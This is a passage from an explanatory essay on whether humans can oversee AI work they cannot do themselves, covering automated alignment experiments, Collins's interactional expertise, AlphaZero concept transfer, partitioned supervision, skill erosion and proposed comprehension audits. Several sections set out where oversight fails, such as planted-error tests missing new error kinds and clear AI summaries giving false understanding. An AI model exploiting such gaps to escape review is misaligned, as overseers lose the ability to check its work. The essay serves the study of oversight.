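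In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. A weaker model had therefore improved a stronger one's behaviour, although Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the stronger model's score on that same audit.

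### Work that has no score

In both experiments, the agents could track their progress with a score. The first score was based on correct answers that the researchers had hidden, and the second on tests of known faults. The results are good evidence that AI can do safety research when people can supply such a score. They are much weaker evidence about work that has none, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Another version of their paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

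The experiments do change what people need to spend their time on. Wen and colleagues think the main difficulty is shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good measures for the agents to score well on. But deciding whether a test measures honesty is a fuzzy task too. PGR has the same limitation, because calculating the ceiling requires correct answers, and nobody has those for the question of which future models will turn out to be dangerous. A training method that recovers 97% of the gap on chatbot replies might recover 90% or 10% on that question, and its developers would have no direct way to tell which.

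Alien science, meaning work that humans can't understand, would also be harder to accept when it can be neither proved nor tested. People can soon check a hurricane forecast against the weather, but if an AI gave an incomprehensible argument that its successor was safe, they would have no comparable way to test that argument before the successor was released.

Bowkis and colleagues propose to study oversight on fuzzy tasks whose answers somebody already knows. Non-experts could combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another, with AI help, and experts could grade their conclusions. An AI could also work on a research question that people settled after its training data ended, or hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, also with AI help, tried to find them. They also suggest making real research easier to review by having an AI condense a large body of it into a few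 new studies that people have time to read properly.

These tests could show which methods of oversight fail, and finding out this way would do much less harm than finding out from a released model. But as with LIGO's planted signals, a team can hide only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. Catching a new kind still depends on a reviewer who understands the research well enough to notice that something is wrong.

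## Can people who cannot do the work understand enough to oversee it?

Reviewers sometimes find a weakness in work they could not have done themselves. Harry Collins learned to do this in physics by spending a great deal of time with gravitational-wave physicists. By the late 1990s he could argue with them about their detectors, although he could not do their calculations or help build their equipment.

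### Talking like a physicist

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a person can come to understand a practice by talking at length with its practitioners. Collins called this kind of understanding interactional expertise, as opposed to the contributory expertise of people who do the work. One of their examples is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth and could take little part in ordinary activities, but she talked about them fluently.

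They also print part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of LIGO. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down almost far enough, and that the four-kilometre arms of the real detector would supply most of the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more laser light into the arms that the large detector would need. Barish said it had not, and agreed that a new configuration could bring new sources of noise, though he thought they would be routine engineering problems. Collins had not shown that Barish was wrong, but he had found an assumption on which the argument depended, and an overseer needs to be able to ask questions that do this.

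*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of how much Collins understood about the field. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify which were Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The questions involved no mathematics, and the organisers edited the answers to hide differences in style, so the test measured how well Collins could discuss physics, not whether he could do it.

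In the second test, in 2015, Collins and three groups of people answered eight new questions. Four more gravitational-wave physicists, some social scientists and Collins himself then marked the answers, which were in random order. The maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists new to the field | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
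| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Other physicists in the same department | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The groups were small, but the differences were large. The specialists who marked the answers rated Collins almost as highly as the real gravitational-wave physicists. The other physicists worked in the same department as the specialists who answered, yet they did only slightly better than the social scientists, so general scientific training was a poor substitute for long contact with the field. The social scientists who were new to the field gave everybody similar marks, so an overseer in their position could not have told an expert from someone who was guessing.

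Interactional expertise also fades. By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year. His answer to a question about why a detector might be built underground, which blamed changes in the density of the air, was ten years out of date. Physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, but Collins thought all the physicists had got the question wrong.

Collins also no longer knew whom to take seriously, and he found this harder to fix. In 1996 Joseph Weber published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about it at the time, he found that none of them had read it, because they no longer considered Weber credible. Yet the paper looked respectable enough to pass a preprint server's automatic screening in 2015. In the first two days after the real detection of gravitational waves that year, Collins saved emails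 from 45 people and knew only about 20 of them.

### When only machines do the work

Collins and Evans call interactional expertise parasitic, because the language of a field becomes distorted if its speakers lose contact with people who do the work. When only AI systems have a skill, there are no such people. An overseer could talk to the AI systems instead, and they would answer far more questions than a busy physicist would. It is uncertain whether these conversations would produce the same kind of understanding.

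One difficulty is that the AI would have to describe its skill in a language that people developed for their own skills. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins replied that a single lion cub raised among people, if it could learn to talk, could learn to discuss chairs without being able to sit on one. A language model trained on human writing is rather like that cub. A person overseeing a skill that only AI systems have would be in the opposite position, like someone trying to learn the language of a pride of lions.

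It would also be hard to tell whether the person had succeeded. Practising physicists judged Collins's answers, but in these fields the only practitioners would be AI systems. The overseer's own sense of understanding is a poor guide. Collins and Evans warn that a clear account of a science can make readers feel that they understand it when they don't, and language models are very good at writing clear accounts.

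Many cases are less extreme. If an AI's result is close to an existing field, experts can put it into their own terms, as mathematicians did when they rewrote the unit distance proof. Other people can then learn about the result from the experts.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can also try to extract an idea from an AI and teach it directly to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess only by playing against itself (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

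AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, written as a vector v. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with a worse sequence that it had considered, and looked for a v such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred sequence, and z⁻(t) is the list after t moves of the worse one. The product with v measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition means that the better sequence has at least as much of it throughout. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors meet such conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and keeps the concept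 simple.

This produced many candidates, some of them useless or already familiar to chess players. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating each concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than two in every 100 original candidates.

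Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
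| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In a position illustrating one concept, most strong players would capture with a rook to continue attacking the black king, but AlphaZero withdrew its queen and slowly moved its pieces to the other side of the board. A grandmaster called a plan from another puzzle "not natural".

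Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think that players this experienced look for such moves anyway.

The study is weaker evidence about supervision than about learning. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so they measured how much the grandmasters learned to agree with the program. A supervisor also needs to know when the program is wrong. If KataGo had taught Go professionals its own solutions to positions with rings of stones, the best pupils would have learned its mistakes. The world champions still missed more than half of the new puzzles, even though people have studied chess for centuries.

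Some of a program's concepts may be harder to teach than others. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strength. The layers that matter most to its play may therefore have the least in common with human ideas about chess.

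Even so, a supervisor who had learned a few of AlphaZero's ideas could ask better questions about its play, much as Collins could ask Barish about power recycling.

### Pooling what specialists can rule out

Sometimes several people each understand part of a problem that none of them can solve. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but be sure that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgements.

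Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist. For each question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organisers have the right answer; otherwise they can rule out one wrong answer, and the method uses these exclusions.

Let A be the AI's accuracy and r the rate at which it picks the excluded option. When the AI is right, it never picks the excluded option, because that option is wrong. When the AI is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The excluded option is equally likely to be any of these, so it is the AI's choice with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

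r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If there are four options and the AI picks the excluded one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Nobody needs to know the right answer to any of the questions counted.

The organisers need more questions in return, because ruling out one option reveals less than giving the answer. To get an equally precise estimate, they need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions as they would need correct answers. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

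The method fails if the excluded options are not a random choice among the wrong ones. Specialists who could choose what to exclude would probably pick the most obviously wrong option, which the AI would also tend to avoid. If the AI therefore picked the excluded option only 2% of the time, the formula would give an accuracy of 94%, even if the true figure was 70%. Asking a randomly chosen specialist about a fixed option prevents this. A specialist who mistakenly rules out the right answer also makes the AI look less accurate than it is.

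The right answer also has to be on the list. If patients had a disease unknown to medicine, all four specialists could correctly rule out their own option, and whatever the AI chose would be wrong. The AI would pick the excluded option a quarter of the time, so the formula would give an accuracy of 25% when the true figure was zero.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing questions and generated the exclusions from the known answers, so no specialists took part. On a set of medical abstracts, the exclusions gave 68.8% accuracy, compared with 70.4% from correct answers. This supports the mathematics but does not show how well cardiologists could rule out heart disease in cases that baffle everyone else.

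Pooling helps when a problem is too broad for any one person, as when transactional knowledge let weapons laboratories check work across specialities. It does not help with a skill that nobody has even in part, because then nobody can rule anything out. Like a track record, it also gives only an average, which does not establish whether a particular answer is right.

### Losing the skills that oversight needs

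People can lose the partial knowledge that these methods rely on, and using AI may speed up the loss. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about automated industrial plants, pointed out that automation leaves the operator to watch that the system is working and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it isn't. Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them. After several years of only watching, an experienced operator may control a process like a beginner, making it swing above and below the target instead of bringing it there smoothly with a few adjustments. In a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), Bainbridge added that people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need to do unusual things, which takes more skill than normal operation.

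That argument was partly about physical control, and people might still be able to judge work after they lose the ability to do it. Collins could judge physics without ever having done it, but he had to keep talking to people who were still doing it. If a whole profession hands its work to AI, there may eventually be no practitioners left for overseers to talk to.

The best-known evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without this AI after they had begun using it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months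 before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

A fall of that size could matter to patients, and it concerns judgement more than dexterity. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or something else may have differed between the two periods. It is unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just paying less attention when the AI was off. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills in this way.

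Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they did not save a significant amount of time. People need to read and debug code to check an AI's work, so developers who learn with AI may be less able to oversee it. The experiments tested learning, so they do not show that experienced programmers forget what they know.

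Some people at AI companies say staff there already have trouble understanding work done by models. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff now have to ask one copy of a model to read what another has written, whereas people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I don't understand why". These are individual remarks, and people who post about their work may not be typical.

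Bodkin and colleagues measured something similar in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per line of code fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. These figures suggest that reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Some of the new code may need fewer comments, and private laboratories may work differently, but the figures fit the staff's accounts of having more code than they can read.

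### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to reveal this loss before it causes harm. The auditors choose a contribution, which is a piece of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or an experiment and the conclusions drawn from it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for it, however much of it AI did.

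The audit is an oral examination lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The company proposes who will attend. The auditors check that these people were responsible for the work, and they can call others. The staff may use AI to find and display material, but not to work out their answers. They get short notice so that they can't cram. The auditors try to establish what the staff understood when they approved the work. No one has to know everything, but for each important aspect of the work, at least one of them has to be able to answer questions.

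The required depth depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour |

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a lesser gap, or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause the release and internal use of any system that depends on the contribution until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal. Individuals should not be penalized for a failure, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

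A company would not have to audit everything. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, checking 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single critical component that people understand poorly, unless the auditors know where to look.

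Nobody has tried a comprehension audit in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues say the marking criteria need work. They acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. They suggest starting with a pilot in which failures have no binding consequences. They also cite a 1996 experiment that gives one reason to expect some benefit. In it, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

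The audit measures something close to interactional expertise, because the staff have to discuss the work but not repeat it. Collins might well have passed such an audit on a detector he could not have built. Testing for this kind of expertise is reasonable if the staff learned about the work by examining it or by talking to people who had. If they learned about it from the AI's own summary, a good performance may only show that the summary was clear.

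### Audits of work that nobody understands

Under the rules, a team fails and has to stop if nobody can explain how a new piece of software works, but it can pass if nobody can explain why a training method makes a model behave better, because that gap may count as a root cause of the model's behaviour. The two cases are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose an AI finds a strange rule for choosing training examples, and its human colleagues can describe the rule exactly but don't know why it helps. An auditor could call this either a failure to understand the design or an ordinary limit of the science.

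A strict auditor would stop some good work, such as the building of the TEA laser, while a lenient one would let through work whose main risk lies in the part that nobody can explain. Bodkin and colleagues lean towards stopping, because they do not think AI review can replace human understanding until somebody can make a strong case that this is safe. A company that follows their advice must give up some of what AI can do beyond human ability, at least until people catch up.

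An audit can also miss what neither side knows. The original makers of Fogbank could probably have passed one without mentioning the impurity.

Bodkin and colleagues want the audit done by people with specialist expertise in the subject, but no such people exist where only AI has the skill. Auditors without that expertise could make the same mistake as the social scientists in Collins's test, who gave nearly the same marks to good and bad answers about an unfamiliar field.

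Audits are still useful for the work that AI companies do today, most of which competent people could understand if they had the time. Audits give staff a reason to take that time. They may also help preserve the experts who would be the first to notice when the work moves beyond human understanding.

### Checking decisions instead of changes

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) offers a rival proposal. It assumes that people cannot keep up with changes to the code and should not try, so it has them check the decisions and contracts behind a project instead. A decision might record why a program retries a failed payment only three times. A contract sets out what one part of a system promises to another, such as the unit in which it reports a price. These records are short and change less often than the code. People approve them, and automatic checks compare every code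 change with them.

Gholinejad supports this with a simple model of mistakes that come from outdated records. An AI makes r changes a week, and a share f of them rely on a record that is out of date. People can review c changes a week, and a reviewer catches such a change with probability d. When r is larger than c, reviewers see only a share c/r of the changes, so the number that escape is

r × f × (1 − d × c/r)

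Suppose that each change relies on five records, each with an independent 5% chance of being out of date, and that one outdated record makes the change bad. The fraction of bad changes is then f = 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Suppose also that reviewers can check 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the bad ones they check. If the AI makes 100 changes a week, about 4.5 bad ones get through. If it makes 1,000, about 208 get through, which is 46 times as many for ten times the output. An automatic check that covered all 1,000 changes and caught 90% of the bad ones would let through only about 23.

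These figures are illustrations, and Gholinejad reports no measured effect of the proposed system. The 90% is also optimistic unless somebody keeps the records up to date, because an automatic check cannot catch a change that agrees with a wrong record. Records seem to go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 popular software projects and found that almost half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In a typical file that mentioned locations within the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on the counting method. A missing location suggests that nobody has checked the file recently, though it doesn't prove that an instruction is wrong.

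The proposal is attractive for the same reason as machine-checked proof, which lets people read a short statement and leave the long proof to a computer. It also has the same weakness, because somebody has to notice what the short statement leaves out. Programmers often learn what a specification should contain by seeing programs go wrong. If they stop reading changes altogether, their successors may write specifications that look complete but omit requirements earlier programmers learned from experience. Bainbridge's operators had the same difficulty with a plant they no longer ran.

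For ordinary software, combining the two proposals seems sensible. People would spend most of their time on decisions and contracts, and audits would test whether they understood these and a random sample of the changes. Reading the sample would keep them in practice and could reveal requirements that nobody had written down.

When no human understands the work, people have less knowledge to combine, but they can still set limits in terms they know. The engineers responsible for an AI-run power grid could require that the voltage stay within a certain range and that the old control system be ready to take over within seconds. They could check both requirements without understanding how the AI balances the load. They should also run the grid themselves from time to time, so that they have experience when they have to take over. Even then, the AI might have put the grid in a state that the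 old system was not designed to handle and that practice on an ordinary day had not prepared the engineers for.
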